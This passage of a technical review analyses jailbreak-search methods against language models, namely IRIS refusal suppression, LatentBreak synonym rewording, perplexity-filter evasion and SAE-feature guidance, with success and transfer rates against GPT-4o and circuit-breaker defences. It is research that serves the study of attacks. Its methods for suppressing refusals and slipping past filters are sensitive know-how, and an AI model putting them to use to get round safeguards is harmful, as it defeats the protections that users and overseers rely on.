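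IRIS also changes the target reply. Huang and colleagues edit the surrogate directly to erase its refusal direction, let the edited model answer the request, and use that answer in place of "Sure, here is". The search aims for a reply that the model would write if it did not refuse. Producing this reply requires white-box access, but a search could use it without the penalty. *TROPT* (2026), an open framework for this kind of prompt search, treats the penalty and the new target as separate additions to the standard objective.

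### The best of 50 suffixes, without an internal signal

Huang and colleagues first found that a suffix ordinary GCG makes for one request can also work on others. They ran GCG separately on 50 AdvBench requests, then tried each of the 50 suffixes on all 50 requests. The usual success rate counts each suffix only on the request it was made for. By that measure, GCG reached 2% on Llama 3, but the best single suffix worked on 18% of the requests. On Llama 2, the figures were 34% and 88%.

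Luck explains only a little of this. If every one of the 50 suffixes had the same 2% chance of working on any request, the best would typically score 6% or 8%, and almost never 18%, so some suffixes must be much better than others. On Llama 3, no suffix that worked on the request it was optimised for exceeded 6% overall, so the best suffix had failed on its own request. A search that found the best possible suffix for every request would do at least as well as any shared suffix, so GCG must often stop far short of the best. Huang and colleagues restarted GCG with ten random seeds and found that success varied widely between runs, but that some requests still tended to produce better suffixes than others.

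The suffix that worked on 88% of the AdvBench requests to Llama 2 also worked on 80% of 50 requests from another dataset, so its effect extends beyond the requests used to select it. Other researchers have also found that some suffixes work on far more requests than others. Arditi and colleagues generated 100 GCG suffixes for Qwen 1.8B and found one that worked well across many requests, which they used in their experiment on suppressed refusal. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined over 1,000 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

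Selection makes the search take 50 times as much compute, but an attacker can reuse the chosen suffix on any number of requests. Selection can also distort comparisons, because an experiment that uses the best of many suffixes for a new objective and an unselected suffix for the GCG baseline could show a large gain even if the new objective adds nothing.

### What the penalty adds on Llama 3

Huang and colleagues avoided that problem in their main test on Llama 3 by scoring each suffix only on its own request. GCG and AutoDAN each succeeded on 2% of requests, while IRIS combined with GCG succeeded on 58%. A third baseline, SCAV, succeeded on 4%. It is an earlier representation-guided search that trains a classifier on the model's activations and then runs AutoDAN's code.

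The jump from 2% to 58%, or from 1 request to 29, is far too large to be chance. The published variants show where most of it came from:

| Target reply | Refusal penalty | Success on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is" | None (ordinary GCG) | 2% |
| "Sure, here is" | Equal weights | 50% |
| "Sure, here is" | Heavier penalty | 56% |
| The edited model's own reply | Yes | 58% |
| The edited model's own reply | None | Not reported |
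| None | Penalty alone | Not reported |

Adding the penalty to the standard target accounts for 48 of the 56 points. The custom replies contributed at most 8 points, or four requests, and perhaps only one request if the 58% run also used the heavier penalty. With 50 requests, even a difference of four could be chance. Huang and colleagues also tried β = 0 and β = 1 but don't give the results, so we can't tell whether the penalty would have worked without any target reply.

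Collu and colleagues' reversed-score test showed that a search can succeed without help from its score. That is less of a concern here because GCG submits one suffix at the end of each run, whereas Mechanistic AutoDAN could test a new prompt every round. GCG's 2% success rate with the standard objective also shows how little the search achieves without the added term. A different second term might have helped too. Huang and colleagues suspect that the standard objective leads GCG into poor solutions, and almost any additional term might lead it out of some of them. Penalising a random direction, with everything else fixed, would test whether the choice of the refusal direction matters. Huang and colleagues' activation plots can't test this, because they only show that successful IRIS suffixes bring harmful requests close to harmless ones along the refusal direction, which is what the search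 optimises for.

The same suffixes transferred well to three of four other open models. On Vicuna and two versions of Mistral, suffixes from IRIS with GCG succeeded on 82% to 90% of requests, compared with 8%, 12% and 44% for suffixes from GCG alone. (The paper's tables disagree about which GCG figure belongs to which model, but IRIS is far ahead either way.) On Llama 2, IRIS with GCG succeeded on only 8%. Selection may again explain part of the gain. When Huang and colleagues picked the best ordinary GCG suffix for each of the same three models, it succeeded on 26%, 84% and 94% of requests, so on two of the three, choosing among suffixes did about as much as using the internal signal.

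### From Llama 3 to GPT-4o

For the commercial models, Huang and colleagues applied one selected suffix to 50 new AdvBench requests. They also report most of the attacks without selection, with each suffix tried only on its own request. These are the results on GPT-4o:

| Attack, run on Llama 3 | Each suffix on its own request | One selected suffix on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | 2% |
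| IRIS with GCG | Not reported | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 56% |
| SCAV | 6% | 60% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 54% | 76% |

In the right-hand column, adding IRIS raised success by 20 points with either search method, while replacing GCG with AutoDAN raised it by 54 points, with or without IRIS. The template-based search therefore contributed more to the 76% than the internal signal did. The pattern was similar on GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, adding IRIS to GCG helped more than switching to AutoDAN. IRIS with GCG reached 30% and 86% on those models, respectively, compared with 14% and 72% for AutoDAN alone.

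Without selection (the left-hand column), AutoDAN's template succeeded on 2% of requests on GPT-4o, and adding IRIS raised this to 54%. Selection alone raised it to 56%. Averaged over the four GPT models, AutoDAN succeeded on 2.5% of requests with neither, 42.5% with IRIS, 50.5% with selection and 76% with both. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, presumably because a search that reliably finds good suffixes has less to gain from picking the best one. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that how far a suffix pushes activations away from the refusal direction is the suffix property that best predicts transfer, so selection may be finding by trial the same kind of suffix that IRIS searches for directly.

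The advantage of IRIS shrinks when an attacker can send many suffixes. When Huang and colleagues counted a request as solved if any of 50 suffixes worked, SCAV reached 92% on GPT-4o, IRIS with AutoDAN 86% and AutoDAN 70%. On OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, the single selected suffix gave 66% for IRIS with AutoDAN, 40% for SCAV and 28% for AutoDAN, but with all 50 suffixes SCAV reached 80% and IRIS with AutoDAN 78%. These results suggest that the particular strength of IRIS is finding one suffix that works on many requests. They don't favour output-only search, because SCAV and IRIS both use activations.

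#### Which model chose the suffix

How much access the attack needs depends on which model's replies were used to select the best suffix. The paper defines the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target models, which implies that the target's own replies were used. Trying 50 suffixes on 50 requests would then take 2,500 replies from GPT-4o before the test began. A caption in the same paper gives a count of only 50 replies for a test with one suffix, which either excludes the replies used for selection or applies only if they came from another model. The 2024 workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, suggests that the target's replies were used, since it reports that each target model had a different best suffix among those made on Llama 2.

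If GPT-4o's replies determined which suffix was chosen, Huang and colleagues' claim that the attacker queries the target once per request describes only the test. The full attack would combine a white-box search on Llama 3 with a small black-box search on GPT-4o. The comparison between methods would still be fair if every method's suffix was selected the same way. *Breadth Beats Depth* shows that an attacker can avoid such queries by choosing the final suffix using measurements on the source model only, before any test on a target.

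Huang and colleagues made and selected the suffixes on one set of 50 AdvBench requests and tested them on another. The suffix for GPT-4o worked on 76% of the second set, slightly below the 82% that the workshop version reports for the first. Its success rate was much lower on HarmBench, whose requests come from a different source. There the same judge, Llama Guard 2, counted 44% as successes, and HarmBench's own classifier counted 56%. Huang and colleagues consider Llama Guard's figures lower bounds because it missed some harmful replies, particularly in foreign languages. But on GPT-4 it counted more successes than the HarmBench classifier, 32% against 26%, so it does not always err on the low side.

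All these targets are models from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates don't predict how today's models would respond. They show that, at the time, a suffix found on an 8-billion-parameter open model could jailbreak much larger commercial models, including early reasoning models.

### 74% or 25% against circuit breakers

Huang and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to divert its internal representations when they turn harmful. The abstract gives a success rate of 25% against this defence, while the main results include one of 74%. The two figures come from different attacks, requests and judges:

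| Attack | Requests | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS with GCG | AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 74% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 46% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | HarmBench | HarmBench classifier | 25% |

Changing the search method accounts for 28 points of the difference, and changing both the requests and the judge accounts for another 21. An early abstract of *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reported 96%, but later versions replaced that figure.

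The abstract compares its 25% with 2.5% for white-box GCG. Huang and colleagues took the 2.5% from the paper that introduced the defence, so they are comparing a suffix chosen from 50 with another team's run. In their own tests without selection, ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama 3 succeeded on 18% of AdvBench requests to the defended model, but on only 2% of requests to Llama 3 itself. AutoDAN's rate likewise rose from 2% to 16%. A defence should not make a model easier to attack, so perhaps the retraining weakened ordinary refusals, or perhaps Llama Guard counted some broken replies as harmful. Either would make the 74% harder to interpret.

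The ranking of the search methods also reversed. On the defended Llama 3, IRIS with GCG did best, ahead of IRIS with AutoDAN (46% success), AutoDAN alone (34%) and SCAV (10%). One likely reason is that the defended model is a retrained copy of the surrogate, so a gradient search on Llama 3 comes close to a white-box attack on it. Huang and colleagues found that erasing Llama 3's refusal direction from the defended copy made it comply with 94% of requests, so the direction still controlled refusal there. But this similarity can't fully explain the ranking, because IRIS with GCG also did best on a defended version of Mistral, at 90%. On that model, adding IRIS to AutoDAN lowered its success from 70% to 56%.

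### Suppressing refusal without asking for a reply

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) partly makes up for the missing test of the penalty alone. Cakar, Guan and Kehe replaced GCG's target reply with several objectives that use only the refusal direction. They trained one universal suffix for each objective on Llama 2 7B and tested it on new requests with three measures of success. The first only checks whether the reply lacks stock refusal phrases.

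| Objective | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG's target reply | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection at one token, all layers | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection at one token, one layer | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Projection at all tokens, all layers | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direct edit that erases the direction | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The internal objectives matched or beat GCG on the phrase check, and Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal across the whole model works best. But almost none of the suffixes produced harmful replies by the other two measures. The phrase check is a poor measure of compliance, because 39% of replies to requests with no suffix also passed it, though neither judge found any of those replies harmful.

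The objective that covers one token at all layers is essentially IRIS's penalty without the output term, and it did no better than GCG. This result is weak evidence against the penalty, because GCG's rate of 0% suggests that the searches were too short for either objective to succeed. Each row also comes from a single suffix, and Huang and colleagues found large differences between suffixes from the same objective, so another run could easily change the ranking.

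Akar's suffixes, which matched steered activations, also avoided refusal phrases far more often than they produced compliance. A reply without a refusal can still be evasive, incoherent or off-topic, and a refusal-only objective does not discourage such replies. The output term in IRIS does discourage them, as does the target phrase in GCG. This may be why combining the output and refusal terms succeeded on Llama 3, while the refusal-only searches on other models mostly failed.

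Neither of these 2026 experiments tried the combined objective or used a model released in 2026. Cakar and colleagues attacked the Gemma 3 models, released in 2025, but with a faster version of GCG that aims for an ordinary target reply. Its success rate, measured by the phrase check, fell from 58% on the 1B model to 34% on the 4B and 0% on the 12B. Those results don't test the refusal penalty, for which the strongest evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024.

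## Word substitution guided by distance to harmless prompts: LatentBreak

Whereas IRIS relied on suffixes of odd tokens or on AutoDAN's long template, *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) rewords the harmful request itself. It replaces words with near-synonyms and uses the target model's activations to decide which replacements to keep. The resulting prompts are short and mostly readable, and most pass a perplexity filter that stops nearly every prompt from GCG, random search and AutoDAN. The readability comes from the synonyms, but using the activations seems to have made the attack succeed more often.

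### Replacing one word at a time

The search first averages the target model's activations at one layer over a set of harmless prompts. If μ is this average and z(p) is the activation for a prompt p, the score is the straight-line distance between them:

d(p) = ‖z(p) − μ‖

The search then goes through the request word by word. For each word, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, suggests replacements that fit the sentence. The search keeps a replacement if it brings the activation closer to μ than any earlier version did and GPT-4o-mini judges that the request still has the same aim. After each pass, the target model answers the current version, and a second judge checks whether the answer complies with the request.

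In the two-dimensional Python example, "Could you help me kill a Python process?" has the activation (3, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, −2), so the distance between them is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6. Replacing "kill" with "stop" moves the activation to (1, 0) and reduces the distance to 2. The search would keep "stop", provided the judge classified the question's meaning as unchanged.

Distance can also separate points with the same projection onto the refusal direction, such as (1, 0) and (−3, 3), which lie 2 and about 6.4 units from the harmless mean μ. But distance reflects every difference from the average harmless prompt, including topic and length, so a harmless question about an unusual subject may lie far from μ.

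Neither condition for keeping a word requires ordinary wording. Mura and colleagues acknowledge that the search doesn't minimise perplexity and suggest adding a perplexity penalty.

### Perplexity in a sliding window

The perplexity of a whole prompt depends on how surprising its tokens are on average. To find the oddest part of a prompt, Mura and colleagues calculate the perplexity of every run of W consecutive tokens and take the highest value:

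MaxPPL(p) = max over t of exp(−(1/W) × (log P(t) + log P(t+1) + … + log P(t+W−1)))

Here P(t) is the probability a language model gives the token at position t, based on the tokens before it. The main experiments use windows of ten tokens. The filter rejects a prompt if any window's value exceeds a limit, which Mura and colleagues set so that the filter would reject 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The limit therefore depends on the three prompts in that set with the highest values.

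A whole-prompt average can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a fluent 500-token template has a perplexity of 10 and a 25-token suffix has a perplexity of 100,000. The perplexity of the two together is

10^((500 × 1 + 25 × 5) / 525) ≈ 15.5

which looks like ordinary text, while the highest window still reaches 100,000. If the same suffix follows a 20-token request with no template, the whole-prompt figure rises to about 1,670. A filter that averages over the whole prompt can therefore catch GCG and miss random search with a template, even if their suffixes are equally odd.

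### Success before and after filtering

Mura and colleagues attacked 13 open models with 159 HarmBench requests and scored the replies with HarmBench's classifier. In the table, SAA is random search with its handwritten template, and R2D2 is a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG-style attacks. Each cell shows the percentage success rate before and after filtering.

| Target | Request alone | GCG | SAA | PAIR | TAP | LatentBreak |
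|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 → 0 | 32.7 → 0 | 57.9 → 0 | 6.9 → 3.1 | 5.0 → 1.9 | 10.7 → 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 → 0 | 1.9 → 0 | 91.2 → 0 | – | – | 28.3 → 23.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 → 42.8 | 79.3 → 0 | 82.4 → 3.1 | 56.6 → 18.9 | 69.8 → 20.1 | 87.4 → 83.7 |
| R2D2 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 0 → 0 | 0.6 → 0 | 57.2 → 20.7 | 78.6 → 18.8 | 22.0 → 20.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | – | – | 10.7 → 9.4 |

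Without the filter, SAA beat LatentBreak on eight of the 13 models. With the filter, LatentBreak beat every other white-box or score-access attack on all 13. On R2D2, however, the two black-box attacks did far better than LatentBreak without the filter and about as well with it. A difference of two points is about three requests, so none of the three attacks has a clear lead on R2D2 with the filter.

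The success rates on some older models include many requests that needed no attack. Qwen 7B complied with 43% of the requests as written, and LatentBreak raised that by 44 points to 87%. On Vicuna 13B, it added 41 points to a starting rate of 34%. The Llama 3 figure is uncertain because an appendix that repeats the measurement with three random seeds gives 19.5% before filtering instead of 28.3%. The results hardly varied between seeds, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

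OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, is the newest model in the experiment. LatentBreak succeeded on 17 of the 159 requests (10.7%), while GCG, SAA and AutoDAN failed on all of them. Unlike LatentBreak, these three attacks try to make the reply begin with an affirmative phrase, which may be a poor target for a model that begins by reasoning about the request. Mura and colleagues did not run PAIR or TAP on this model, but PAIR succeeded far more often than 10.7% of the time on both gpt-oss models when He and colleagues tested it with other requests and another judge. LatentBreak's lead over those three attacks is therefore weak evidence that it beats black-box search on gpt-oss.

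LatentBreak's prompts are also much shorter than those of the other attacks. On Llama 3 8B, LatentBreak lengthened the average request from 16.5 tokens to 20.4, while GCG's prompts averaged 37 tokens, SAA's 473 and AutoDAN's 855. PAIR's and TAP's prompts, tested on other models, averaged between 110 and 149 tokens. LatentBreak's prompts still grow because some replacements are phrases or rarer words that span several tokens.

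### What the filter detects

The choice of model for computing perplexity changes the results considerably. Mura and colleagues compared 13 models in this role and chose Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, the defended model that IRIS also attacked. These are success rates averaged over the 13 targets:

| Filter | GCG | SAA | AutoDAN | LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 54% | 29% | 42% |
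| Whole-prompt average, target model | 1% | 54% | 29% | 29% |
| Sliding window, ordinary Llama 3 8B | 0% | 19% | 26% | 38% |
| Sliding window, Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 1% | 0% | 39% |

When the filter averages over the whole prompt, SAA clearly beats LatentBreak, because LatentBreak's short prompts have little ordinary text to offset an unusual word. On Gemma 7B, this filter rejected all of LatentBreak's successful prompts, but it also rejected every unmodified request that had succeeded.

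AutoDAN's prompts are mostly readable prose, and the perplexity filter passes nearly all of its successful ones when it uses ordinary Llama 3, but none when it uses the version with circuit breakers. In one example, the defended model gave an AutoDAN prompt a peak perplexity of about 1.28 million, compared with 324,000 for a prompt ending in GCG's gibberish. Perhaps the defence disrupts the model's predictions when it processes a familiar kind of jailbreak, which would make the filter partly a jailbreak detector. If so, AutoDAN's failure against this filter is poor evidence that its prompts are less fluent than LatentBreak's.

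PAIR and TAP may have lost successes for the same reason. The filter removed about two thirds of PAIR's successes on Qwen 7B, whereas the word-pair filter used by Boreiko and colleagues hardly affected PAIR on any model. Mura and colleagues attribute the loss to local spikes in long prompts, but they report PAIR and TAP only with the defended model as the filter. Repeating the test with ordinary Llama 3 as the filter would show how much of the loss comes from wording.

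Mura and colleagues also didn't adapt the other attacks to the filter. Random search, which Boreiko and colleagues adapted to a sliding-window filter, succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with LatentBreak's 8% under the filter used here. The comparison is rough, because the sliding-window filter was looser, rejecting only 0.1% of ordinary prompts, and the test had only 50 requests. Even so, the fall of SAA from 91.2% to 0% on Llama 3 shows how the filter affects an attack that wasn't adapted to it, and doesn't establish that LatentBreak would beat an adapted attack.

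### What the activations add

In an appendix, Mura and colleagues tested the internal score more directly by comparing LatentBreak with a variant they built, LogitBreak, which uses the same synonyms, passes and judges but keeps replacements that make an affirmative opening more likely. On 50 AdvBench requests to each of seven models, the average success rate was 49% for LatentBreak, 17% for LogitBreak and 9% for the unmodified requests. LatentBreak led on all seven models, by six percentage points on Llama 2 and 46 on Gemma 7B. This is good evidence for the score, since the two searches choose from the same kind of replacements.

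The comparison gives LatentBreak an advantage because Mura and colleagues tuned its layer for each model. They ran the attack at every layer on 50 AdvBench requests and looked for one with high success and well-separated harmless and harmful averages. If they compared the two scores on the same 50 requests, LatentBreak was tuned on the requests it was tested on. Even if the requests were different, LatentBreak had the advantage of trying dozens of layers, while the other score used a single fixed opening phrase. Tuning could explain a gain of three requests on Llama 2, but hardly a gain of 23 on Gemma.

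The score is also closer to the model's output than it sounds, because the best layer was the last one on seven of the 13 models. If the search reads the activation at the prompt's last token, as such methods usually do, computing the probabilities of the reply's first token from that activation takes only a small further calculation. A prompt whose activation is close to the harmless average would then be one that the model begins to answer roughly as it does harmless prompts. LogitBreak may have failed because it rewarded one fixed opening, rather than because it used the output. Testing a score that compares the whole distribution of first tokens with the average for harmless prompts would show which explanation is right.

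Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a control that accepts synonyms at random. This gap matters because Collu and colleagues found that reversing their probe's score did not reduce success on small models. The LogitBreak variant partly fills the gap. It had the same synonyms available and as many attempts, yet it never succeeded on either Llama model, so rewording and repeated testing can't be enough there. But a search whose score seldom improves keeps most of the original wording and tests fewer distinct prompts. A better control would replace as many words as LatentBreak does but choose the replacements at random.

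LatentBreak can stop at the first of up to 30 replies that the classifier counts as a success, which gives the classifier many chances to mistake a failure for a success. LogitBreak gave it the same number of chances and scored 0% on Llama 2 and Llama 3, so false successes must have been rare on those models.

A change in meaning is harder to rule out. The meaning judge's instructions are to accept a rewording if the two prompts could reasonably lead to similar outcomes. In one published example, the attack replaced a word for forging a document with a neutral word for composing one, and the printed part of the reply describes what a legitimate document of that kind contains. Making a request milder brings its activation closer to the harmless average and so improves its score, just as suffixes that changed the subject scored well on the probe in subspace rerouting. The HarmBench classifier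 should catch the clearest cases.

#### The number of evaluations

A typical HarmBench request has about 15 words. With up to 20 replacements per word, one pass evaluates about 300 candidates, and 30 passes evaluate about 9,000, a small fraction of GCG's usual budget. On Llama 2 7B, where LatentBreak's prompts average 24 tokens, 9,000 evaluations take roughly

9,000 × 24 × 13.5 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁵ operations

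This estimate is less than a tenth of the median for random search on the same model in the experiments by Boreiko and colleagues, though random search succeeded far more often. It omits the chat template, the replies and the calls to GPT-4o-mini, which suggests synonyms up to 450 times and judges the meaning of promising candidates.

The search for the best layer adds much more computation. Running the attack on 50 requests at each of 32 layers takes 1,600 searches, about ten times as many as the 159 in the main test. An attacker could reuse the chosen layer for later requests to the same model, but would have to repeat the layer search for each new model. Stopping the model's calculation at the chosen layer would save little, because that layer was in the last third of the model for every target except Vicuna.

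Mura and colleagues tested each LatentBreak prompt only on the model it was made for and left transfer to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether prompts found with this internal score also work on other models.

### Readable proposals make readable prompts

LatentBreak starts from ordinary requests, and its search makes them slightly less fluent. In one example, replacing a single word raised the peak perplexity from 85 to 127, and several of the prompts printed in the paper are stilted or ungrammatical. If the internal score favoured fluent text, perplexity should have stayed the same or fallen. A perplexity filter reduced the average success rate from 42% to 39% and left the average for unmodified requests almost unchanged at 10%.

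Mura and colleagues used the same score with a different source of proposals, a random search over a string of tokens placed before the request. They kept changes that reduced the distance to the harmless average. Longer strings succeeded more often on Mistral 7B. The paper doesn't report the perplexity of these prompts, but nothing in the procedure would have made a string of random tokens readable. Measuring LogitBreak's perplexity would also test whether the proposals determine fluency. If they do, its prompts should be about as fluent as LatentBreak's.

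Subspace rerouting complicates this account a little. Winninger and colleagues used no synonyms, yet some of their short suffixes read like phrases, and words such as "ethical" and "simulation" recurred even in otherwise unreadable suffixes. When they instead searched for a word that would trigger refusal at the end of "How to create a", they found slurs and words such as "scam" and "malicious". An internal score can evidently favour words with certain associations. But this last search only had to add a word to an existing sentence, which is much easier than making a whole string grammatical.

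Other researchers have built fluency into the objective. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG to find text that strongly activates a chosen part of a model. Their method, called EPO, maximises

f(t) − λ × (average surprise per token)

where f(t) is the strength of the activation for text t, and λ sets how much fluency counts. EPO searches with several values of λ at once, because a prompt with a stronger activation is often less fluent.

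*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) kept EPO's objective but improved how the search proposes candidates. In one version, GPT-4o periodically rewrote the candidates. In another, the search froze the tokens that contributed most to the activation, along with some random ones, and a second language model filled in the rest. The paper compared only texts whose perplexity was in the range typical of human writing. The second version produced a stronger activation than ordinary EPO on 60% of the features tested and a weaker one on 37%. GPT-4o alone wrote fluent text but produced a stronger activation than EPO on only about 3% of features. Most of GCG's texts were too odd to fall within the perplexity range. Access to the model's internals helped the search reach the activation, and the language models helped keep the text readable.

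*LARGO* separates these two jobs completely. It first optimises a vector inside the model, without using any text, and then has the same model turn that vector into natural language, so the fluency comes from the model's ability to write.

A person or an attacker model can write readable jailbreaks without access to the target model's internals. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes prompts that use role-play, hypothetical scenarios or rephrased instructions and have the perplexity of ordinary text. These prompts contain no short string whose removal would make them harmless, so a defence designed to find such strings would not detect them.

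## Attacks that use sparse autoencoder features

LatentBreak's distance score doesn't separate refusal from topic or length. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might, which would let a search reduce the activation of features that lead to refusal without changing the subject of the request. But in the only published test that compares SAE features with the refusal direction for guiding jailbreak searches, the search using SAE features succeeded about a third as often, although its prompts may have transferred better.

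### What separate features could add

In the two-dimensional Python example, suppose an SAE has learned two features. One has the direction (1, 0) and responds to violent words, and the other has the direction (0, 1) and becomes active before a refusal. With the harmless average as the constant, the activation for "How do I kill a Python process?" is

(3, 2) = (1, −2) + 2 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)

so the violence feature has strength 2 and the refusal feature strength 4. These are the values for three wordings, the last of them new:

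| Wording | Activation | Violence feature | Refusal feature | Projection onto refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | (3, 2) | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Could you help me stop a Python process? | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Which command kills a Python process? | (3, −1.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The last two wordings have the same projection onto the refusal direction, so a search guided by that direction can't rank one above the other. A search guided by the refusal feature would pick "Which command kills a Python process?", which keeps the original verb. Scoring prompts with this feature might avoid the drift in subspace rerouting, where suffixes that changed the subject scored well on the probe.

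*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B have separate features for harm and refusal. For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers picked the features that did most to cause refusal. Seven features on Gemma and ten on Llama appeared in every category, and the researchers treated these as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features by about half on both models. Suppressing a random set of features 100 times larger weakened them by only 5% on Gemma and 19% on Llama, which suggests that the harm features help to trigger the refusal features.

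The refusal features also weakened more when a jailbreak worked. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plain versions of the same requests. The features were 73% weaker on Gemma and 40% weaker on Llama when the disguise worked, but only 18% and 10% weaker when it failed.

An ordinary probe can miss the difference between a request that is harmful and one that the model will refuse. Yeo and colleagues trained probes to tell plain harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on successful jailbreaks, which a probe that detects refusal should label "harmless". On Llama, a probe that read the whole activation labeled 3% of the jailbreaks harmless, compared with 66% for a probe that read only the refusal features. On Gemma the figures were 52% and 85%. This is the best evidence that features could guide a search better than an ordinary probe. But Yeo and colleagues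 did not test the refusal direction on the same task, so the gain may come from concentrating on refusal and not from the SAE.

### Choosing features, and what they leave out

Finding features that control refusal usually starts with the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues first took the ten features at each layer whose directions were closest to it, because searching the whole dictionary often returned irrelevant features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also extracts the refusal direction before choosing a refusal feature. Features chosen this way may miss parts of refusal that the direction doesn't capture. Yeo and colleagues treat erasing the refusal direction as the upper bound for what editing features can achieve.

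A short list of features may also miss some of the many sources of refusal. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to pick the 1% of a model's neurons most responsible for refusal. The two selections overlapped by 3% to 6%, yet either was enough to make a model refuse. If SAE features are similarly redundant, a prompt could suppress one set while another still produces the refusal.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that only one of the features that make up its model's refusal direction accounted for the direction's causal effect, and that it worked by producing "As", the first word of a stock refusal. A search that lowered this feature would do nearly the same thing as an output-only search that made "As" less likely. Such a search might avoid the stock phrase without getting an answer, as Akar's suffixes often did.

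An SAE's reconstruction also omits part of the activation, which the model's later layers still use. A prompt could therefore bring every refusal feature to zero and still trigger refusal through the omitted part. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that adversarial suffixes worked less often when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation at one layer. One possible reason is that suffixes work partly through what the SAE omits, which a feature score can't measure.

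Features may also be less informative on the prompts a search produces. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) compared 4,571 prompts that jailbroke Llama 3.1 8B with 5,367 that failed. The successful prompts activated more features at the last token, some of them possibly spurious. An SAE trained on ordinary text may represent such prompts less reliably, and the labels people give its features may be less accurate for them.

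SAEs also take more computation to train than probes. Winninger and colleagues trained their probes in about 15 minutes, whereas Shu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation*, used eight data-centre graphics processors to train a separate SAE for each of 15 layers of Llama 2 7B. Their SAEs' reconstructions tended to get worse in later layers, which is a problem because LatentBreak's best layer was in the last third of nearly every model. Attackers can avoid training SAEs by downloading public ones, as Yeo and colleagues did, but these are available only for some models.

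### The SAE version of IRIS

Huang and colleagues tried SAE features in place of the refusal direction in IRIS. They compared the features that harmful and harmless requests activate, then had the search penalise the harmful ones and reward the safe ones. In a third version, they used the SAE to strengthen the refusal direction itself. All three versions ran on Llama 3 with GCG's method of proposing tokens, and Huang and colleagues also tried the resulting suffixes on Llama 2:

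| Internal signal | Success on Llama 3 | Transfer to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 50% | 8% |
| SAE features | 16% | 20% |
| Refusal direction strengthened with the SAE | 30% | 32% |

On Llama 3, attacks using the refusal direction succeeded on 25 of 50 requests and those using SAE features on 8, a gap too large to be chance. Ordinary GCG succeeded on only one. The SAE version was weaker only on Llama 3, although Huang and colleagues call it "consistently weaker". On Llama 2, the refusal direction had 4 successes, the SAE features 10 and the strengthened direction 16. The difference between 4 and 10 could be chance, but the one between 4 and 16 probably isn't.

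The strengthened direction reached 32% on Llama 2, well above the 8% reached by the best version of IRIS with GCG. The SAE may have helped remove details specific to Llama 3 from the signal, which would make the search harder on that model but its prompts more general. Results on one target model are not enough to establish this, and Huang and colleagues did not test these suffixes on any commercial model.

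The strengthened direction was also slightly better for editing the model directly. Erasing it made Llama 3 comply with 98% of requests, compared with 94% for the original direction, a difference of only two requests. But when used to guide a prompt search, the strengthened direction had a success rate 20 points lower than the original. A signal that works well for direct edits is therefore not always a good target for a search.

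### Finding text that activates a feature

Winninger and colleagues also used SAE features as targets, but to interpret them, not to jailbreak a model. They took a feature of GPT-2 small (2019) that responds to words about firearms. Starting without a meaningful prompt, they searched for text that activated the feature as strongly as possible. The resulting strings contained words such as "weapon" among unrelated fragments, which confirmed the feature's label.

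Only about one run in five gave interpretable text, compared with one in three when the target was the refusal direction. The failed runs usually got stuck with the feature at zero, probably because an SAE sets a feature to exactly zero whenever its raw value is below a cutoff. Small changes to the prompt then don't change the score, so the gradient can't guide the search. A projection onto a direction has no such flat region. A jailbreak search that lowers a refusal feature would have this problem once the feature reached zero, because the score could no longer show whether the prompt was still improving.

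ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, includes 205 sparse autoencoder features, some of them related to refusal. It measures how strongly a text activates a feature, not whether the model complies. Its results also show that feature labels can be unreliable. GPT-4o relied on one feature's misleading published description and wrote text that barely activated it, while the gradient search showed that the feature mostly responded to the number 1. A search that picked refusal features by their labels could easily target the wrong ones.

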